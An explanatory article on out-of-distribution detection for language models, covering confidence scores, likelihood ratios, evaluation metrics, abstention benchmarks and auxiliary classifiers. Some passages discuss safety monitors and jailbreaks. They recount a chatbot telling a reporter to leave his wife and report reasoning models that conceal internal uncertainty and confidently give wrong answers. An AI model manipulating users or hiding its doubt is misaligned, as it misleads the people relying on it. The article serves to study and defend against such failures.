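# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed language models

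## What counts as an out-of-distribution input for a language model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to build or test a machine-learning system. A deployed system can then abstain, refuse or hand the case to a person. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, later in text classifiers, and more recently in models that write text.

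A chat given to a model trained to summarise news is a simple example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model called PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC news stories. *What is this Article about?* (2019) reports that XSum contains 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, each paired with the professionally written sentence that introduces it. Ren's team then gave the model texts from other sources, including chats from *SAMSum Corpus* (2019), which Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues had asked linguists to write in the style of a messenger app. In one chat, Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing the wedding planner after work, and Chuck asks if he can order the seafood tagliatelle. PEGASUS will summarise this as it would a BBC story, without flagging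 it as unusual. An OOD detector is a separate component added to flag such inputs.

A *distribution* here means a source of inputs, described by how probable each possible input is. Under the XSum distribution, a report on a court case is fairly probable and a chat full of emoticons is very improbable. Nobody can write such a distribution down, so developers work with a sample from it. The *reference set* is the sample that defines what counts as familiar for a given detector. Ren's team used 10,000 XSum articles for their summariser. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and OOD otherwise. Whether a text is OOD therefore depends on the reference set. The chat about the wedding planner is OOD relative to BBC articles but ID relative to other chats.

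Some researchers define the term by probability instead. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines a text x as OOD when p(x) < ε, where p is the probability of x under the familiar source and ε is a small cutoff. The two definitions usually cover the same texts, but not always. When Ren and colleagues tested a translation model on legal texts from another corpus, every detector they tried did about as well as guessing, or worse. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, more than a held-out sample of the training data did. They are OOD by source but arguably not by probability. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, noted that there was little agreement on a formal definition. Most experiments define OOD by source, because researchers can look up where a text came from but not its probability.

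### Scores, thresholds and what they are made of

A detector gives each input an *OOD score*, a number that is higher when the input looks less familiar. The score only has to rank inputs sensibly; it need not be a probability. The system flags every input that scores above a *threshold*, which developers can set using familiar data alone. Hofmann's team, for instance, set it so that 95% of a fresh sample of familiar texts pass, accepting that 5% of familiar texts will be flagged.

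Many scores draw on quantities that a language model computes anyway. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Perplexity* summarises how badly those predictions went. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on up to token T, then

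perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ).

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that text is 4, and if it assigns each token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Lower token probabilities mean higher perplexity, which can be computed for the user's prompt or the model's reply.

*Hidden states* are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer of a language model computes for each token. Texts that the model processes in similar ways tend to have vectors that are close together, so distance from the reference set's vectors can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. Ren and colleagues represent a whole text with a single vector by averaging the final layer's vectors over all its tokens. Averaging is convenient but loses information. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts in two dimensions. Each familiar text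 has one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). The familiar tokens are far from the unfamiliar ones, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0).

### Which training distribution?

The reference set is easy to choose for the BBC summariser but harder for a general-purpose chat model, because "the training distribution" could mean several different bodies of text, and the same input can be in-distribution for one and out-of-distribution for another.

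"In-distribution" could mean similar to the pretraining text, the vast collection of web pages, books and code from which the model first learns to predict tokens. By that definition, it is hard to find anything OOD. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the line between ID and OOD as having become blurry for models with training data this broad. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then testing it on stories with errors deliberately added, so that the typos are new to the model. For most large models, outsiders cannot check whether an input is new, because the developer keeps the training data private. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation, uses the category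 "assumed shift" for studies that assume their test data differ from the training data without verifying it. That assumption can make a model seem to generalise better than it does, since, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a model may look robust on a benchmark simply because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

Post-training data is a narrower candidate. It consists of the examples of instructions, answers and refusals from which a pretrained model learns how to behave. The labelled data used to train a *guard model*, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or conversation is safe, is narrower still. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and allowed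 a further 533,620 examples of general instruction-following. They deliberately left several known kinds of failure out of this data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They acknowledge that not all of these failures are new relative to the pretraining text, but argue that a model learns what counts as safe mainly in post-training, so a failure missing from that stage still counts as new for a guard model.

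An operator might instead want to know whether a prompt resembles those the service normally gets, such as last month's traffic. That reference set becomes outdated. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts that real users had sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, which measures the overlap between two collections of text, with values near 0 indicating a large shift. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average. Prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

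Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution can depend heavily on the reference data, as Feng's team showed in a test with Swahili. They machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili and passed them to a monitor that combined a guard model with a detector based on hidden states. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, the monitor flagged only 7.6%, although the language model and the kind of conversation had not changed.

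Whether an input is out of distribution also depends on what counts as the input. A detector placed before the model checks only the prompt, while a monitor placed after it checks the prompt and reply together. An ordinary prompt followed by a bizarre reply is therefore in distribution for the detector but possibly out of distribution for the monitor. *From Approximation to Emergence* also counts the way people interact with the model, the goals and the scoring rule as part of the distribution. On that view, giving a chat model access to a new tool can be a shift even if users keep typing the same prompts, and a detector that compares only prompts would miss it.

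### Kinds and degrees of shift

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies data shifts by splitting the joint probability of inputs x and correct outputs y into two factors: p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule linking them to correct outputs does not, as when a model that summarises articles is given a chat to summarise. Under *label shift*, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs change. The review's example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for a mascara. Under *full shift*, both change. A detector that scores only inputs works on p(x), so it cannot detect a pure label shift.

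Arora and colleagues make a distinction that is more useful for text. A *semantic shift* changes the features that determine the correct label, as when a classifier that sorts news into politics and sport receives an article about cookery. A *background shift* changes features that don't affect the label, such as style, genre or format. The Swahili conversations are close to a pure background shift, because the requests and proper answers are the same as in English. The messenger chats combine both kinds. Weddings and tagliatelle are unusual topics for BBC reports, and the form also differs. Gliwa and colleagues note that people in chats talk about themselves, abbreviate ("u r gr8") and spread the important facts across several speakers' turns. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, Arora's team found that detectors based on a classifier's confidence and detectors based on the probability of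 the text behaved differently on the two kinds of shift, so a result on one kind is weak evidence about the other.

Researchers call inputs *near OOD* when they differ slightly from the reference set and *far OOD* when they differ greatly. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, Ren and colleagues treat articles from other news publishers as near and chats or forum posts as far. They support this distinction by measuring vocabulary overlap, the share of all distinct words in two collections that appear in both. The overlap with the training articles is 32.4% for new BBC articles, 31.1% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 10.4% for the SAMSum chats. No agreed figure separates near from far, and a model can still answer badly when an input is near OOD. Given an article from the CNN and Daily Mail collection about a man who fled the police in Kansas City, the summariser produced only "All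 images are copyrighted."

### How researchers measure a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 chats, which it should flag, and 20 BBC articles, which it should let through. The scores are invented.

| OOD score | Chats | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 |

*Recall* is the share of target cases, here the chats, that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of ordinary cases, here the articles, that it flags by mistake. If the detector flags only scores of 9, recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the FPR is zero. Lowering the threshold to 6 raises recall to 95%, or 19 chats, but also flags two articles, an FPR of 10%. *FPR@95* is the FPR when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the targets, so here it is 10%.

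*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen chat scores higher than a randomly chosen article. The table allows 20 × 20 = 400 such pairings. The 15 chats with a score of 9 each score higher than all 20 articles (300 pairings), the four at 6 each score higher than 18 (72 pairings), and the one at 2 scores higher than 14. The chat therefore scores higher in 386 of 400 pairings, an AUROC of 0.965. Random scores would give about 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking runs backward. When Ren's team used the perplexity of the summaries as the score, the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.424, so those articles tended to look more familiar than the BBC's own.

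Papers differ on which class they call positive. Ren and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, as does the example above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count familiar inputs as positive, and Hofmann's team set their threshold in the same way. Their FPR@95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In the table, accepting 19 of the 20 articles means accepting every input with a score up to 7, including five chats, so FPR@95 is 25%. The same detector and data gave 10% under the first convention. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in wide use, along with papers that don't specify which they follow. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

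A weakness of AUROC is that it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one at a time. Humblot-Renaux's team set the threshold for ODIN, the image detector that Liang's paper introduced, so that it flagged 5% of familiar images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images in one collection and 50.9% of those in another, a set of photographed house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, which most readers would consider good.

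### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

An OOD score measures only how unfamiliar an input is relative to a named reference set. This is easy to confuse with whether the model's answer will be wrong or its behaviour unsafe. Feng and colleagues separate unfamiliarity from safety by assigning the question "is this safe?" to the guard model and "is this something I've seen before?" to the OOD detector. Using unfamiliarity as a sign of error or danger requires an assumption about where errors and dangers occur, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

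Each property can occur without the others. One detector that Ren and colleagues built for their translation model distinguished a 2014 collection of news sentences from the model's training source fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86. Yet the model translated the news sentences slightly better, scoring 0.731 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training source. Familiar inputs do not guarantee good output either. Human raters gave the BBC summariser's summaries of BBC articles about 3.5 out of 5 on average. A flawed news summary is a mistake, but not in itself unsafe behaviour. One of the MOOD test sets pairs familiar prompts, drawn from the same source as the training data, with unsafe replies in which the assistant tries to control what the user does. Such replies need not contain factual errors. Feng's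 team modelled the set on a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife.

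## Confidence scores: token probabilities, perplexity and stated doubt

The OOD scores that need the least computation use the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. If no answer gets a high probability, the input may be unlike the training data, or it may be familiar but ambiguous, or just difficult. The probability alone cannot separate these cases.

### Maximum softmax probability

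Take a classifier that sorts news articles into politics, sport and business. For each article it computes three numbers called *logits*, f₁, f₂ and f₃, one per class. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + exp(f₃)).

Suppose a classifier gives an election report logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these, 0.84. A recipe fits none of the classes and might get logits of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for a maximum of 0.49. A detector that flags inputs with a low maximum would flag the recipe, but it might also flag an ordinary article about government funding for a football stadium, since politics and sport both fit.

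Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They tested how well the score separated a classifier's correct answers from its errors, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a classifier that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC was 0.82 for detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting customer reviews of products. Results were worse when the unfamiliar text was close to the training text. For a classifier trained on 15 internet newsgroups, the AUROC was 0.75 for detecting posts from five other newsgroups. For a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for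 words from blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper.

Ranking inputs by a classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar ones even when the percentages are misleading at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually got even higher confidence, so the ranking still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

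### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −7, −9 and −10, even though every class in the second case has a low logit. The exponential also magnifies small differences. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives a confidence above 99%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Under a mild condition on the network, as an input moves outward from the origin in almost any direction, the probability of one class approaches 1. This happens because the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside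 each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin must eventually enter a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. If the leading logit gains 2 per step and its nearest rival gains 1.5, the gap widens by 0.5 per step, which drives the probability of the leading class toward 1.

Hein's team also showed that some classifiers avoid this problem. A radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from its training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. The ReLU theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded and tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so the theorem does not prove that a language model must be overconfident about strange text. It does show that confidence does not always fall as inputs become less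 familiar.

### Two repairs: ODIN and energy

ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes both the softmax and the image. It first divides every logit by a *temperature* T:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T).

At T = 1,000, the maximum probability for logits of 3, 1 and 0 drops from 0.84 to 0.3339, barely above one third. It is no longer usable as a confidence, but ranking inputs by it can give a different and more useful order. At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, and much less on its lead over the second-highest logit.

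ODIN then works out which way to change each pixel to raise the log of the maximum probability, and moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

ODIN runs the altered image x̃ through the network and uses the new maximum probability as the score. The change tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Liang's team trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the plain softmax score also accepted 34.7% of cropped images from another collection, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. On a harder test with 100 familiar classes and resized images, the figures were 82.2% and 44.3%. The team tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, which a deployed detector would not have, although they reported that the choice of tuning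 images seemed to matter little.

ODIN needs a second forward pass, and a backward pass to find the gradient. It cannot be applied directly to text, because words are discrete and cannot be shifted by a small amount such as 0.0012. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with DNA sequences, which are written in four letters. They perturbed the input to the network's last layer instead, and AUROC rose from 0.634 with plain softmax to 0.697. ODIN also does not solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified. A higher temperature only means that an input must lie further out before confidence approaches 1, and the perturbation moves inputs toward higher confidence.

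The *energy score* keeps the information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

E(x) = −T × log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T).

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −7, −9 and −10, but with T = 1 their energies are −3.17 and 6.83. Inputs with higher energy are treated as less familiar. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the top logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so these differences partly cancel in the softmax score. In one of Liu's examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a photographed house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

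Across six collections of unfamiliar images, energy cut the average share wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0% when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on images of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Calculating energy adds almost no computation. Liu's team argued that energy tracks how probable an input is, because training pushes energy down on familiar data. But adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities or the training loss, so training does not determine the energy's level. Each network therefore needs a check that familiar inputs get lower energy.

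### From one label to a whole reply

A language model performs a softmax at every position in a text, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. The *sequence log-probability* of a reply y to a prompt x is the sum over all T tokens:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x).

This sum of log-probabilities penalises length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give −3.5, while 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give −5.3, so the longer reply looks less likely even though each of its tokens has a higher probability. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, which gives 2 for the short reply and 1.11 for the long one. Ren and colleagues, who tested the news summariser, treat perplexity as the closest counterpart to maximum softmax probability for generated text, though they found it a poor OOD detector in summarisation.

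Perplexity takes little extra computation if the operator has access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services hide. It measures how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how certain the model is about the content. Asked for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" while giving little to any other city. Averaging over tokens can also hide a serious doubt, such as one about an invented date. If the date has a probability of 0.1 and the other 49 tokens in a 50-token reply have 0.95, perplexity is 1.10, compared with 1.05 if the date also had 0.95.

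### When unfamiliar data looks more probable

Perplexity on the input can mislead, even though it seems a more direct test, because a model may give unfamiliar data a higher probability than data like its training set. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to any image, after training it on CIFAR-10 photographs. The results were measured in bits per dimension, an image counterpart of log perplexity that averages over colour values, with lower numbers for more probable images. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Other kinds of generative model had the same problem, but a model trained on house numbers did not give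 the photographs a higher probability.

A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet nearly every real sequence has around 60 heads, because there are so many ways to arrange them, so all heads is untypical of the coin. The house numbers are likewise individually probable but untypical under the model. Nalisnick's team traced the effect, for a simplified version of Glow, to the averages and variances of the pixel values. House numbers vary less than the photographs and lie nearer the centre of the distribution the model has learned. Under the definition of OOD as p(x) < ε, both the run of heads and the house numbers would count as familiar.

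Ren, Liu and colleagues found a related cause in features that say little about what an image or sequence contains. They trained a model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The digits looked more probable, with an AUROC of 0.091. Likelihood rose closely with the share of black pixels, which are easy to predict and which dominated the total. In text, common function words might play the same part. Their correction compares two models:

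LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

Here p is the probability from a model trained on familiar data, and p₀ is the probability from a *background model*. The team trained the background model on the same data after randomly changing some of the values, often 10% to 20% of them. This damaged the meaningful patterns but kept the general statistics. Black pixels raise both probabilities about equally, so their effect on the ratio cancels out. The ratio therefore measures how much the familiar patterns help to predict the input, and a low ratio indicates unfamiliar data.

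With this *likelihood ratio*, AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for distinguishing digits from clothing, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. DNA was harder, and the ratio improved AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 when the team trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on 60 discovered later. The method assumes that both models capture the background equally well, and it requires a second model and some tuning.

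A language-model version replaces the background model with a general-purpose model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, for example to stop a health adviser from helping with tax fraud. Their system, VALID, lets a large model L write a reply and then scores that reply with a small model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. It accepts the reply if

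log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k × N,

where N is the number of tokens and k is a threshold. If it rejects the reply, it tries again up to a fixed number of times and then abstains.

In the paper's illustration, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 in an on-subject reply and 0.01 in an off-subject one. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for the on-subject reply and 3.3 bits per token for the off-subject one. If the threshold were not multiplied by N, ten on-subject tokens (10 bits) would score as more unusual than two off-subject tokens (6.6 bits). G's probabilities don't depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise them by rewording the request. This lets Emde's team bound the probability of any particular reply, whatever the prompt. With k = 2 and one attempt, the probability of a given ten-token off-subject reply in this example is at most about 10⁻¹⁴.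 The bound applies to each reply separately, and there are far too many possible off-subject replies to add up their bounds.

### Sampling several answers

A different way to measure doubt is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialised classifier decides. *Semantic entropy* is then

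SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C),

where P(C) is the probability of group C. In the simplest version, that is the share of the sampled answers in the group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, however differently they are worded. If eight agree and two give another answer, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar's team call *confabulation*, a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far weaker than those of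 2026.

This method takes much more compute than perplexity because it generates ten full answers and compares them, though the simplest version needs only the text of the replies and works through any service. Longer replies take even more compute. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into separate factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

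Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. The team's system treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, and so overstated the model's uncertainty. More importantly, semantic entropy misses an unfamiliar input that produces the same wrong answer every time, because ten answers with the same meaning score 0. It can also flag a harmless request such as "suggest a name for my cat", which has many acceptable answers.

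### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator can also prompt the model to assess its own answer. In *P(True)*, the prompt shows the model its answer next to several alternatives it generated, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True" as the next token. This requires access to token probabilities, a few worked examples and extra sampling for the alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with model size. Having the model state its confidence after the answer, as in "I am 80% sure", takes less computation because it adds only a few tokens. But the percentage is also generated text, and on an unfamiliar question it may be as unreliable as the answer.

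A model that gives its confidence as a percentage is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier research. With the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities that their answers were correct, and further training improved stated confidence. However, several studies found that stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks.

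### Whether models abstain, and what post-training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how models respond, without special instructions, to questions they should not answer definitively. Their benchmark contains over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which leaves out the dog's weight. A model passes by asking for the missing detail, expressing doubt or declining to answer. The 20 models tested included GPT-4o and o1. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

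No model was reliable across the datasets. Recall, meaning how often a model abstained when it should have, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performing about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When the team let one of them reason for longer, its answers to solvable problems became more accurate, but its abstention on unsolvable ones stayed the same or got worse.

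The study also tested the Tülu 3 series of models at successive stages of post-training. Training on example conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse replies, generally improved abstention. However, on questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply after training on example conversations. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, reduced abstention.

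Scoring rules offer one explanation for overconfidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that most benchmarks use the first rule and that this reinforces overconfidence during post-training.

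A model that abstains less may still have internal signs of doubt. Kirichenko's team found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often do not say so. Post-training can thus weaken the link between a model's internal uncertainty and its final reply, and the effect on calibration depends on what developers reward. Prompts can partly restore the link. An instruction describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

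AA-Omniscience measures abstention on 6,000 obscure factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one that asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The questions are hard but mostly not new: fewer than 2% first became answerable in 2025. Abstaining on them is therefore a test of whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, which is narrower than recognising unfamiliar inputs in general. The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is

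wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

The differences were even larger a year later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published by the same firm in October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. General ability does not explain the spread. Carbon and Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index of overall capability, but Opus 5.5's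 hallucination rate is more than four times Carbon's.

A high hallucination rate does not always mean more wrong answers in total. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to get wrong. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, it is wrong about 12% of the time. A model that answers 40% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 11%, is wrong about 7% of the time but gives no fully correct answer to 60% of the questions.

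## Auxiliary classifiers trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs

An *auxiliary classifier* learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly, whereas confidence scores come from a model that learned another task. It can be a separate model or a small addition to the main one, and its training requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers cannot collect in advance the unfamiliar inputs that a system will receive, so they use *stand-in outliers* from another source and hope that a classifier that rejects these will also reject other unfamiliar inputs.

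### Building the classifier

Ren and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for their BBC summariser. Their familiar examples were XSum articles, and their stand-in outliers came from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They ran both through the summariser and averaged the final-layer hidden states, which gave one vector h per text. They then fitted a *logistic regression*, which multiplies each of the vector's d numbers by a weight and adds a constant:

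s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The result, s, is the logit. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns it into the probability that the text is an outlier. Training adjusts the weights so that outliers get high probabilities and familiar texts get low ones. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and training produces s = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. A text with the vector (3, 1) gets a logit of 4, or a 98% probability of being an outlier, and a text with the vector (0, 1) gets −2, or 12%.

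Ren's team used the logit itself as the OOD score. The probability always rises with the logit, so the two would rank texts identically if there were no rounding, but logits of 10 and 20 correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, which both round to 1 at 16-bit precision. The score adds almost no computation, because the summariser produces the hidden states anyway. A second version used the hidden states of the summary instead of the article. Both versions separated BBC articles from other texts well, but they did not clearly distinguish near OOD from far OOD. A small neural network can replace the logistic regression if a weighted sum is too simple to separate the two groups.

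### What an ideal classifier learns

Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar examples at an input x, p_out(x) the density of stand-in outliers, and π the share of outliers in the training data. If the classifier gives x a probability q of being an outlier, then x contributes

−π p_out(x) log q − (1 − π) p_in(x) log(1 − q)

to the average training loss. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best possible answer:

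q = π p_out(x) / ( π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x) ).

The logit is log(q / (1 − q)), which simplifies to

s(x) = log( p_out(x) / p_in(x) ) + log( π / (1 − π) ).

An ideal classifier's logit is the log of the ratio of outlier density to familiar density, plus a constant. If the training data contains equal numbers of outliers and familiar texts, the constant is zero, and a text 20 times as common among outliers as among familiar texts gets a logit of log 20, or 3.0. With four familiar texts for every outlier, that logit falls to 1.6, but every other logit falls by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

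Apart from its sign and the constant, this is the likelihood ratio from the previous section. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that several apparently different detectors estimate the same ratio and differ mainly in their choice of outliers. Scoring images by their probability alone is equivalent to using a classifier that separates familiar images from uniform noise. This helps explain why probability was so poor at detecting images of house numbers, since telling photographs from noise requires little knowledge of what the photographs show.

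Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how rare a text is overall. A text with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under both sources gets a log ratio of 0, the same as a text that is equally common in both. Where both densities are zero, the ratio is undefined, and the classifier can give any answer without affecting its training loss. In the two-dimensional example, a text at (−30, 1) would get a logit of −62 and look extremely familiar, even if no training text were near it. Bitterwolf's team therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole space of possible inputs, but this is hard to do for text.

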